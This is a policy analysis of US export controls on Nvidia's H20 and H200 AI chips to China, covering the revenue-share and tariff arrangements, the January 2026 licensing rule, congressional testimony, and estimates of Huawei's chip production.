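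The Pentagon named Alibaba as a Chinese military company in June 2026, according to FDD (2026). In a CSET study cited by CNAS, nearly three-quarters of the entities that had won several AI contracts for the People's Liberation Army were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Scholars have found dozens of military tenders for tools built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*.

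This is good evidence that the Chinese military wants civilian AI, but weaker evidence about what additional H200s would do for it. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the army can use them without compelling anyone, just as it can use American models with published weights. Pottinger said H200s would improve China's nuclear weapons, precision strikes, biological warfare and much else, but didn't explain how they would help with each. The military benefit probably comes mainly through better general models, and its size depends on how much those models would improve with more chips.

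There is also evidence against Huang's claim that the Chinese military doesn't need Nvidia's chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the military is actively seeking them. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving H100s and H200s and called the chips "integral to modern military applications". Hours later, Trump approved H200 sales. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether he agreed with the Justice Department and, if so, how he justified the sales. The department's statement undercut the administration's own position, although it came from a prosecutors' press release rather than an intelligence assessment.

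### Why they object to the H20

Supporters of strict controls object to selling China the H20 because, although it is poor at training models, it is good at running them. Running models has become more important, partly because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer and so generate far more text for each question.

Developers also train these models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts. Much of that training consists of generating text, which the H20 does well. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H20 couldn't have trained the base model behind R1, DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, but might have helped with the later stage that turned the base model into R1. He recommended banning the chip.

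The House Select Committee on China, chaired by Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, went further than Amodei, concluding in April 2025 that H20s were instrumental in making R1. That July, after the administration decided to allow H20 sales again, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick to object. His letter, summarised in the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), also cited evidence that Tencent had trained massive AI systems on large clusters of H20s.

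Moolenaar argued that officials should compare the H20 with the chips China can make in quantity, not with Nvidia's best. His comparison is the right way to measure what China gains from a sale. Whether the United States stays ahead also depends on the chips its own companies have, so officials need both comparisons.

### Military rivalry, commerce and AI safety

Pottinger and Moolenaar support these controls mainly because they fear a stronger Chinese military. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei shares that fear and adds one about repression. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI could do much of the surveillance and enforcement instead. At Davos that month, he said selling China advanced chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling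 Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The military and repression arguments both depend on the Chinese state benefiting from chips that private companies buy.

The commercial argument holds even if China's military gains nothing from the chips. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. David Feith argued in his Senate Banking Committee testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), that Nvidia's market share in China is the wrong measure of American success. American companies also sell cloud services, models and applications, and Chinese rivals could use Nvidia's chips to compete with them. The argument depends on those companies losing more business than Nvidia would gain in sales.

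Anthropic would benefit commercially if fewer chips went to China, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of chips itself. Readers have reason to allow for that interest, as they do for Nvidia's, but neither company's interest makes its argument wrong.

Amodei's safety argument is that denying China chips would give American labs more time to make their systems safe. If American and Chinese labs are nearly level, each has a reason to release models quickly and skip precautions. Politicians also hesitate to regulate, because opponents can say that China will pull ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this objection is "absolutely correct" as things stand. A country can gain a lead by speeding up its own work, but that leaves less time for care. Denying chips to the other side widens the lead without the country having to hurry its own work. He suggested that if the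 United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.

The argument depends on the lead being large enough. In 2026, Anthropic estimated it at several months or more, so a six-month delay could have used up most or all of it. The company said tighter controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

American companies would also have to spend the extra time on safety instead of racing one another. Amodei answers that Congress can bind all of them with one law, which it can't do to Chinese labs. But he wrote in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation he wanted. With the controls but without the regulation, the lead might do little to make companies more cautious. Amodei said in the interview that the plan "may be futile".

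Anthropic thinks Beijing would be more willing to discuss AI safety with a United States that was well ahead in AI. Chinese leaders might instead see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back and refuse to cooperate. Amodei was already sceptical about cooperation in early 2025, and said that, as he understood it, American officials had raised AI safety with China and met little interest.

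### Where supporters disagree

Supporters disagree about whether any sales are acceptable. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, told Moolenaar's committee in April 2026 that Washington should grant no licences for advanced AI chips to China. The Carnegie Endowment is more concerned with volume and sees a large difference between selling a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and selling several million. CNAS opposes the sales but calculates that the American lead would still widen if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling each year. FDD argues that even small shipments are dangerous because the Chinese military may use the chips directly.

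Capping the number of chips sold to China makes sense if the danger comes from China's total computing power and Washington can keep to the cap. A complete ban is easier to justify if a few thousand chips could make a military difference, or if each concession leads to another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwells to China once they are no longer its best chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*.

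Moolenaar's 2025 letter proposed a middle course in which a "floating technical benchmark" would limit chip sales to just above what China can make. Nvidia could then sell chips slightly better than Huawei's and take some of its customers, which is close to Huang's own reasoning. Officials would have to know what Chinese factories can produce in quantity and update the limit promptly. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (November 2026), Moolenaar said American companies should never give Chinese firms their "most advanced chips", which does not rule out selling them weaker ones.

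They also disagree about exports to the rest of the world. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) backed the AI Diffusion rule and asked for stronger controls two weeks before exporters had to comply. Feith said the Trump administration had "some good reasons" to stop enforcing the rule, and he wants America to "export confidently to allies and trusted partners". Worldwide caps are easier to justify if chips reach China through so many countries that officials can't police individual buyers. Feith's approach requires officials to catch smugglers and Chinese subsidiaries one by one.

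Denying China advanced chips has proved difficult. Feith told senators that dropping the diffusion rule had apparently opened a loophole for Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwells. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Supporters of export controls have also become more worried about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. Amodei was less concerned about this in early 2025, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at once, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. By May 2026 Anthropic wanted Washington to block such rentals as well.

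Feith thinks chipmaking machines may matter even more than chips, because China could use them to make its own chips. Amodei would withhold both. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, supports controls on the machines but argues that broad limits on chips speed up China's progress. But the better the machine controls work, the less Huawei can expand into the market Nvidia leaves, which weakens the case for selling China chips.

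## The H20 and H200: selling to China for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration took a middle course between Nvidia and those who want to stop all sales. It kept the company's newest chips off the Chinese market, allowed sales of older ones to approved buyers, and asked for a share of the revenue. It tried this first with the H20 in 2025 and then with the much faster H200.

### Officials' reasons

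David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, and other officials made the strategic case for the sales. They argued that shipping advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and its Chinese rivals from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. This is close to Huang's argument, and Pottinger called it a "fantasy". In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Washington wanted Chinese developers hooked on American technology.

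Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a more formal version when the agency eased its policy on the H200, saying in a press release that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Trump spoke more about money, saying the policy would support jobs and manufacturing and "benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

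The administration also used the chips in trade diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was allowing H20 sales as part of an agreement reached with Beijing in trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation". He said the most advanced AI would bring strategic, military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender to China.

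These reasons don't fit together well. If Washington wants to take customers from Huawei, it should want American chips to be cheap in China, but charging a percentage on each sale makes them more expensive. If the sales are a concession to Beijing, they only have value if Beijing wants the chips, and Chinese officials soon began telling companies not to buy them. A payment to the Treasury also doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military, so it isn't a good reason to permit a dangerous sale.

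Republicans in Congress were divided. Rich McCormick of Georgia welcomed H200 sales because they would let America "continue to be the standard, rather than the beta", as quoted in The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. He also defended the new rule's conditions against Democratic critics at the same hearing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*.

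### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20 was within the limits of the 2023 rule, so BIS could not use that rule to stop it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it now needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or link bandwidth, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered AMD's comparable MI308, according to a letter to Trump from members of Congress that Rep. Linda Sánchez's office (2025) published.

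Customers outside China who could buy an H100 had little reason to want the much slower H20, so Nvidia couldn't simply sell its stock elsewhere. It warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, then reused some materials and took the $4.5 billion charge already mentioned.

About three months later, the administration reversed its decision, and Bessent and other officials announced that it would grant licences. In his July letter opposing the reversal, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar also argued that Chinese competitors couldn't match the scale at which Nvidia could produce the H20. If so, a ban would leave many Chinese buyers with no substitute instead of sending them all to Huawei.

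By then, Nvidia had already suffered most of the financial damage. The reversal gave it a chance to sell chips it had written off, but each shipment still needed a licence. On 11 August, a company spokesperson said Nvidia hadn't shipped an H20 to China for months.

That month Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China in exchange for the licences. He told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% and that they had settled on 15%. The Wire China described the payment as "gratuity-like".

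Chinese authorities, meanwhile, summoned Nvidia in July over alleged tracking and remote-control risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and in August they urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. By late October, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales. The US government's 15% share would have been $7.5 million, far less than the charge Nvidia had taken in the spring.

### The legal problem with a 15% share

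The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Delegates from the southern states insisted on this in 1787 because they feared that Congress would tax their crops. The Supreme Court still applies the clause strictly. In 1998 it unanimously stopped the government from charging exporters a harbour tax of 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The court held that the government may charge exporters for a service, but that the charge has to match it, and a percentage of the cargo's value doesn't measure how much a ship uses a harbour.

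A 15% share of revenue looks much more like a tax than a fee for a service. BIS does about the same work on an application whether the chips cost $1 million or $100 million, but 15% of the larger sale would be a hundred times as much.

The administration had a possible answer to the constitutional objection. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, could send H20s to China without bringing them into the United States. Those chips would arguably not be "exported from any State", so the Export Clause might not protect them.

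That argument doesn't get around the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its powers. The Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application, and makes no exception for goods made abroad. Officials could have argued that Nvidia was paying for permission to sell, not for consideration of its application, or that it had agreed to pay voluntarily. Neither argument is strong, because a company can't get permission without applying for it, and an agreement is hard to call voluntary if officials will withhold the licence otherwise.

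Lawmakers raised the legal problem at once. Moolenaar said he had questions about the legal basis, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). In its letter, Sánchez's office asked the administration to explain the "constitutional basis for taxing the exports of American firms". However, courts decide such questions only when someone directly injured sues. Nvidia was the obvious candidate, but it had little reason to fight the officials deciding on its licences.

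Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees under oath on 2 December 2026 that the company had shipped a small number of H20s but "didn't pay any 15 percent". He said the administration had expressed an "expectation" that Nvidia would pay, and that he had answered that it wouldn't, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". He cited both the ban on licence fees and the constitutional ban on taxing exports. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) quotes these passages from the transcript.

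Teter's account fits Nvidia's public statements. When Trump announced the arrangement, the company's spokesperson neither confirmed nor rejected it, and said only that Nvidia follows the rules the government sets. According to Teter, there was no rule to follow. As Nvidia's lawyer, he has an interest in showing that the company obeyed the law, but he had no obvious reason to contradict the president's public description of the deal unless his account was true. Nvidia shipped so few H20s that the government lost almost nothing.

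### From a revenue share to an import tariff

The H200 raised the same problem with far more money at stake. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports Teter's testimony that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200 because he believed the older chip could help Nvidia compete with Huawei. Huang met Trump at the White House on 3 December. Teter said the administration wanted more money for the Treasury, and that Trump was "casting around", asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%.

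Huang told Trump that taking 25% of the revenue would make the sales unviable, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters account of the transcript. Trump announced on 8 December that he would allow the sales and take 25%.

When Huang called the 25% charge unviable, he may have meant that Chinese buyers would reject a higher price, or that Nvidia could earn more by selling the same chips elsewhere. He can't have meant that Nvidia would lose money on each chip, because the company keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs and could pay 25 cents and still make a large profit. Nvidia later sold H200s to China under the charge, which suggests that he was bargaining.

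Early accounts differed over what the 25% applied to. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* reported that Trump wanted 25% of the "profits", Nextgov reported a 25% cut of the revenue, and Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported a share of up to 25%. If Nvidia made a gross profit of $70 million on $100 million of chip sales, 25% of the profit would be $17.5 million, while 25% of the revenue would be $25 million.

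In January 2026 the administration instead settled the matter with a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attended Teter's interview and described the tariff as a response to Teter's warning that Nvidia had no legal basis for handing over its profits. The order of events supports Meeks, though government lawyers could have seen the problem on their own.

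An import tariff can raise money from chips sold to China only if they enter the United States first. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the direct route to China bypasses the United States. But the January BIS rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from abroad still face a presumption of denial. The rule also requires an American laboratory to test the chips in the United States. H200s bound for China therefore have to go through the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory tests a sample, before Nvidia can export them under licence.

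Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that the tariff and the licensing rule use the same performance thresholds. The two measures depend on each other, since the rule gives sellers a reason to bring the chips into the United States, where the government collects the tariff on them.

The tariff is legally much safer than a revenue share. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Constitution doesn't forbid taxes on imports. Customs officers charge the duty when the goods arrive, whether or not BIS later grants an export licence, so the duty is hard to describe as a licence fee.

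A challenger could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax. It exempts chips imported for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so most of its revenue from H200s is likely to come from chips that are only passing through the country. Sending the chips through the United States also removes the defence available for the H20, because the H200s are exported from a state. A court would have to decide whether to judge the tariff by when the importer pays it or by the reason for the payment.

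### What the government would collect on $100 million of chips

Suppose Nvidia sells $100 million of chips to a Chinese company and, if a tariff applies, the importer declares the same value to customs.

| | H20: 15% share (August 2025) | H200: 25% share as first announced (December 2025) | H200: 25% import tariff (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the money | Nvidia | Nvidia | The importer, either Nvidia or a company acting for it |
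| When | After the sale | After the sale | When the chips enter the United States, before export |
| Legal authority | None published | None published | Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act |
| Amount | $15 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Left from the sale, before production costs | $85 million | $75 million | $75 million |

Nvidia could try to pass the charge on to the buyer. To keep the full $100 million, it would have to raise the price to about $118 million under the H20 arrangement, or $133 million under a 25% charge on the sale price. Whoever pays, the charge makes Nvidia's chips less competitive with Huawei's.

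The tariff can also bring in less than a quarter of the revenue. Customs officials charge it on the declared value of the goods, which is often what the importer paid its foreign supplier. If Nvidia's importing company bought the finished chips for $40 million and Nvidia sold them in China for $100 million, a 25% duty would come to $10 million, or 10% of the sale. The share therefore depends on who imports the chips and at what price.

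The tariff is also due earlier than a revenue share, which Nvidia would owe only after a sale. It must be paid before the chips leave for China, and Beijing can still refuse to let them in. Importers who re-export goods can ordinarily reclaim most of the duty, so the government will keep most of the money only if it denies them that refund.

### Conditions in the January 2026 rule

BIS published its rule on 15 January 2026. To qualify, a chip must be below the limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth given earlier, and must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The second condition prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip for China just below the limits, as the company had done three times since 2022.

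An exporter must also certify that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what it has shipped of the same product for use in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. But the limit depends on shipments to American customers, not on how many chips China already has or can make. It also applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales of its MI325X to China don't count toward Nvidia's limit.

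Other conditions concern the buyer, which must have procedures to check its customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. The application must describe those procedures and the buyer's physical security. It must also list any remote users that are in, or have a parent company based in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. A Chinese cloud company could therefore have to list thousands of business customers.

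Before each export, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' technical specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal. It may test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. The agency's press release said that the testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule describes checks of processing performance, memory, link speed and similar capabilities. The tests can show whether Nvidia is sending a faster chip than it declared, but not what a Chinese buyer will do with it.

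Once the chips are exported, the government relies largely on the exporter's certifications and the buyer's promises. The rule allows BIS to check them "using any methods it deems appropriate", but doesn't require an inspector to visit a Chinese data centre. Mast stressed at the January hearing that officials would not approve chips for military users. Pottinger replied that this would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce", and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who welcomed the rule, said rules are only as good as the willingness to enforce them.

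The policy also has limits. BIS still presumes that it will refuse exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China, even for chips those companies could apply to receive in China. It also presumes that it will refuse requests from buyers in China to transfer the chips to someone else there. BIS therefore cares in principle about which Chinese company has the chips, as well as how many reach the country.

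### How Chinese buyers' edits reached the government

The published rule left BIS to write detailed conditions into individual licences. Nvidia's prospective customers took part in that work, and there are two accounts of how much they did.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published a summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), on the evening of the interview, five days before the transcript came out. In one heading, the committee says Chinese military companies "Helped Write" America's national security conditions. According to the summary, Teter received the proposed conditions from Kessler around early 2026 and shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which provided edits. He combined their positions and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several government agencies.

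According to AsiaOne, Teter testified that he had helped negotiate the licence conditions at Kessler's request, and had sent a draft to Chinese customers and asked whether they could comply. He then relayed their edits and concerns to American officials. Evans, who cites the transcript of the testimony by page, adds that Kessler wanted a single set of terms and that the call was about which conditions the buyers would accept.

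The summary's heading goes further than this testimony. "Helped write" suggests that the companies' wording went into the final conditions. Teter's reported answers establish that the companies proposed changes and that officials heard them, but not how many changes BIS accepted. When the committee's leaders released the summary, they were also investigating Nvidia and calling for stronger export controls.

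Kessler had a practical reason to ask, because a condition that no buyer can meet amounts to a ban on sales that BIS appears to permit, and Nvidia's customers knew best which conditions they could meet. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but these conditions were meant to restrain the buyers, who had an interest in lighter checks. Officials heard the buyers' views through Nvidia, which wanted the sales to go ahead.

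Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer-screening requirements only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Evans writes that Teter couldn't recall the final threshold but argued that cloud companies might refuse the conditions if they had to examine their small customers closely. A $1 billion threshold would exempt nearly every customer of a Chinese cloud company. A military research institute, for example, could rent a useful amount of computing power for a tiny fraction of that.

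According to the committee's summary, the buyers asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which lawmakers described as reported front companies. When asked whether these might be used for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It did matter under the policy Nvidia was helping to put into practice, because the January rule requires buyers to screen their users and sets a presumption of refusal for transfers inside China. His doubt would be reasonable if the only aim were to limit the number of chips in the country.

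In *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the two chairmen complained that Nvidia had helped "Chinese companies like Alibaba negotiate the security conditions". They said less about Kessler, an official in their own party's administration, although by both accounts Teter was acting at Kessler's request.

### Approvals and shipments

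In the week BIS announced its rule allowing H200 sales to China, Chinese customs authorities told agents that the chips were not permitted into the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them unless absolutely necessary, according to a Reuters report cited by Nextgov. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association advised companies to be cautious about ordering and questioned Washington's "true strategic intent", The Star reported.

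On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By July, BIS had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still minimal (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

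In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips imported under China's own licences. Each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Washington eventually approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the Commerce Department had approved thousands of H200s for firms such as Baidu, BYD, Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon accuses of having Chinese military backing, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls* (2026).

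These approvals may have been legal. A company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies can still receive an export licence, because the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts and BIS uses different rules to decide who counts as a military user. But the approvals weaken Mast's assurance that the rule would keep the chips from military users. If the Pentagon is right about these companies, the safeguards rely on firms with military ties to prevent military use of their own computers.

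There are also signs that BIS approved some licences in a hurry. Kessler pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, says he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. The sources are anonymous and may include officials who lost the argument, but their account fits Teter's sworn testimony that Kessler actively sought terms the buyers could accept.

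Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If these were all H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips. That is consistent with Reuters' report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. A 25% tariff on the full sale value would have raised at most $600 million for the Treasury.

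Teter told Congress that Nvidia had shipped a relatively small number of H200s. The $2.4 billion of shipments was small for Nvidia, at about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, but much larger for the Chinese companies that received the chips. It was also many times the $50 million of H20s that Nvidia had sold under licence a year earlier.

Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips there under licence had already cleared Washington's controls. At the same assumed price, the stock would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's reported sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sold, or Reuters's figure was too high.

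When Kress announced the halt in shipments on 17 November, she said that Nvidia had no current plans to resume them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt would be permanent. Beijing's restrictions are one likely cause, but Nvidia was also under political pressure. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, during a scandal that involved an investigation into chip smuggling. The government issued new export rules the day before the announcement, and on the day of the announcement Nvidia created a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

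When the committees released Teter's testimony on 7 December, Nvidia had not announced any new shipments. The chips already delivered remained in China, and Teter knew of no Nvidia inspections there to confirm that the authorised customers were the ones using them. He couldn't recall whether the licences required inspections, and said he had not started any.

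## Do chip sales hold China back or help it?

Nvidia's November 2026 halt left Chinese companies with the chips they had already imported and whatever they could rent, smuggle or buy at home. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quoted Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, who expected the H20s and H200s already in China to keep current services running for another 6 to 12 months. He thought training the next generation of models would be harder, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months.

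If Huang is right, the halt in sales should help Huawei, which gains the customers and developers that Nvidia loses. Supporters of the controls expect that Huawei won't be able to make up for the lost chips and that Chinese AI will suffer. Both could be right over different periods. The answer depends on what Huawei can make, how much a shortage hurts Chinese labs, and whether Nvidia's customers stay with it.

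### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish production figures, so outsiders rely on leaks or estimate how many chips it could finish from its supply of parts. Some count chips, while others count dies, the separate pieces of processor silicon inside them. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies make 800,000 chips.

McGuire cites the lowest estimate of Huawei's AI chip production, which the US Commerce Department gave in June 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports what Bloomberg's sources said about Huawei's own plans. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (2025), bases its estimate on supplies of silicon and memory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, made a more detailed estimate of the same kind in 2026.

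| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | none given |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign memory |
| McGuire, middle and high cases | 400,000 and 800,000 | 1 million and 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

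The two estimates based on parts agree on about 800,000 chips for 2025, so the Commerce Department's figure was probably far too low. The estimates aren't fully independent, though, because Epoch takes some of its memory figures from SemiAnalysis.

Many of the parts in Huawei's 2025 chips were foreign. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by ordering through another company, Sophgo, in violation of American controls. Chinese firms also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are layered memory dies placed beside the processor. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung shipped 7 million of these stacks in the month between when BIS announced limits on HBM in December 2024 and when companies had to comply. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore better evidence of how it got around the controls than of what Chinese factories can do.

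Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 if it couldn't smuggle in more memory. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch similarly estimates that there will be enough Chinese-made HBM for about 240,000 chips. But Epoch also counts 430,000 chips with memory from the old stockpile or smuggled in during 2025, 80,000 with memory smuggled in during 2026, and 750,000 with a slower type of memory like that in phones and laptops.

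SemiAnalysis had dismissed that slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei found a use for it in the Ascend 950PR, a chip designed for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's prompt. The chip can handle many prompt tokens each time it reads the model from memory, so slow memory matters less. The memory controls still limited Huawei, but less than SemiAnalysis expected.

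Even Epoch's figure for Chinese HBM is uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own brand without naming a supplier. Either Epoch's estimate is too high or Huawei has an undisclosed source.

Chip counts also make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips have the total computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's because it makes about a quarter as many chips and each is about a seventh as fast. Epoch assumes that Huawei provides about 80% of China's domestic computing power, so including Cambricon and other Chinese designers would raise the share to about 5%.

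Nvidia's sales to China are much larger relative to Huawei's output than to Nvidia's own. Nvidia sold an estimated 80,000 H200s there in the quarter to October 2026, adding over a third to the computing power Huawei makes in an average quarter. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stuck in Hong Kong would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

### Ascend chips and the CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 950DT reads memory slightly faster than the H100. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's older 910C performed 60% as well as an H100.

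Huawei's 950 chip is rated slower than its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire thought this might mean that Chinese factories were struggling. A likely reason, according to Epoch AI, is that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has more trouble with large dies because each is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably so that more of them would work.

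Whether China is catching up depends on the period. Another analysis by Epoch AI found that the best Chinese chip was about ten times slower than the best Western one in 2018, but that Huawei's 910C was only about three times slower. However, every 910C that investigators had examined by April 2025 contained dies made by TSMC, so part of that progress depended on Taiwanese manufacturing. Now that Huawei relies more on SMIC, Epoch expects Nvidia's lead to grow from about sevenfold in 2026 to 17.5-fold in 2027. McGuire's forecast is similar, but it also relies on the companies' published plans, so it isn't independent confirmation.

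Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips to work on one task, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwells in a single rack. The figures below come from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) and *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

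| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit speed, petaflops | about 300 | about 180 |
| Speed per chip, petaflops | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Total memory bandwidth (NVL72 = 1) | 2.1 | 1 |
| Power use (NVL72 = 1) | 4.1 | 1 |
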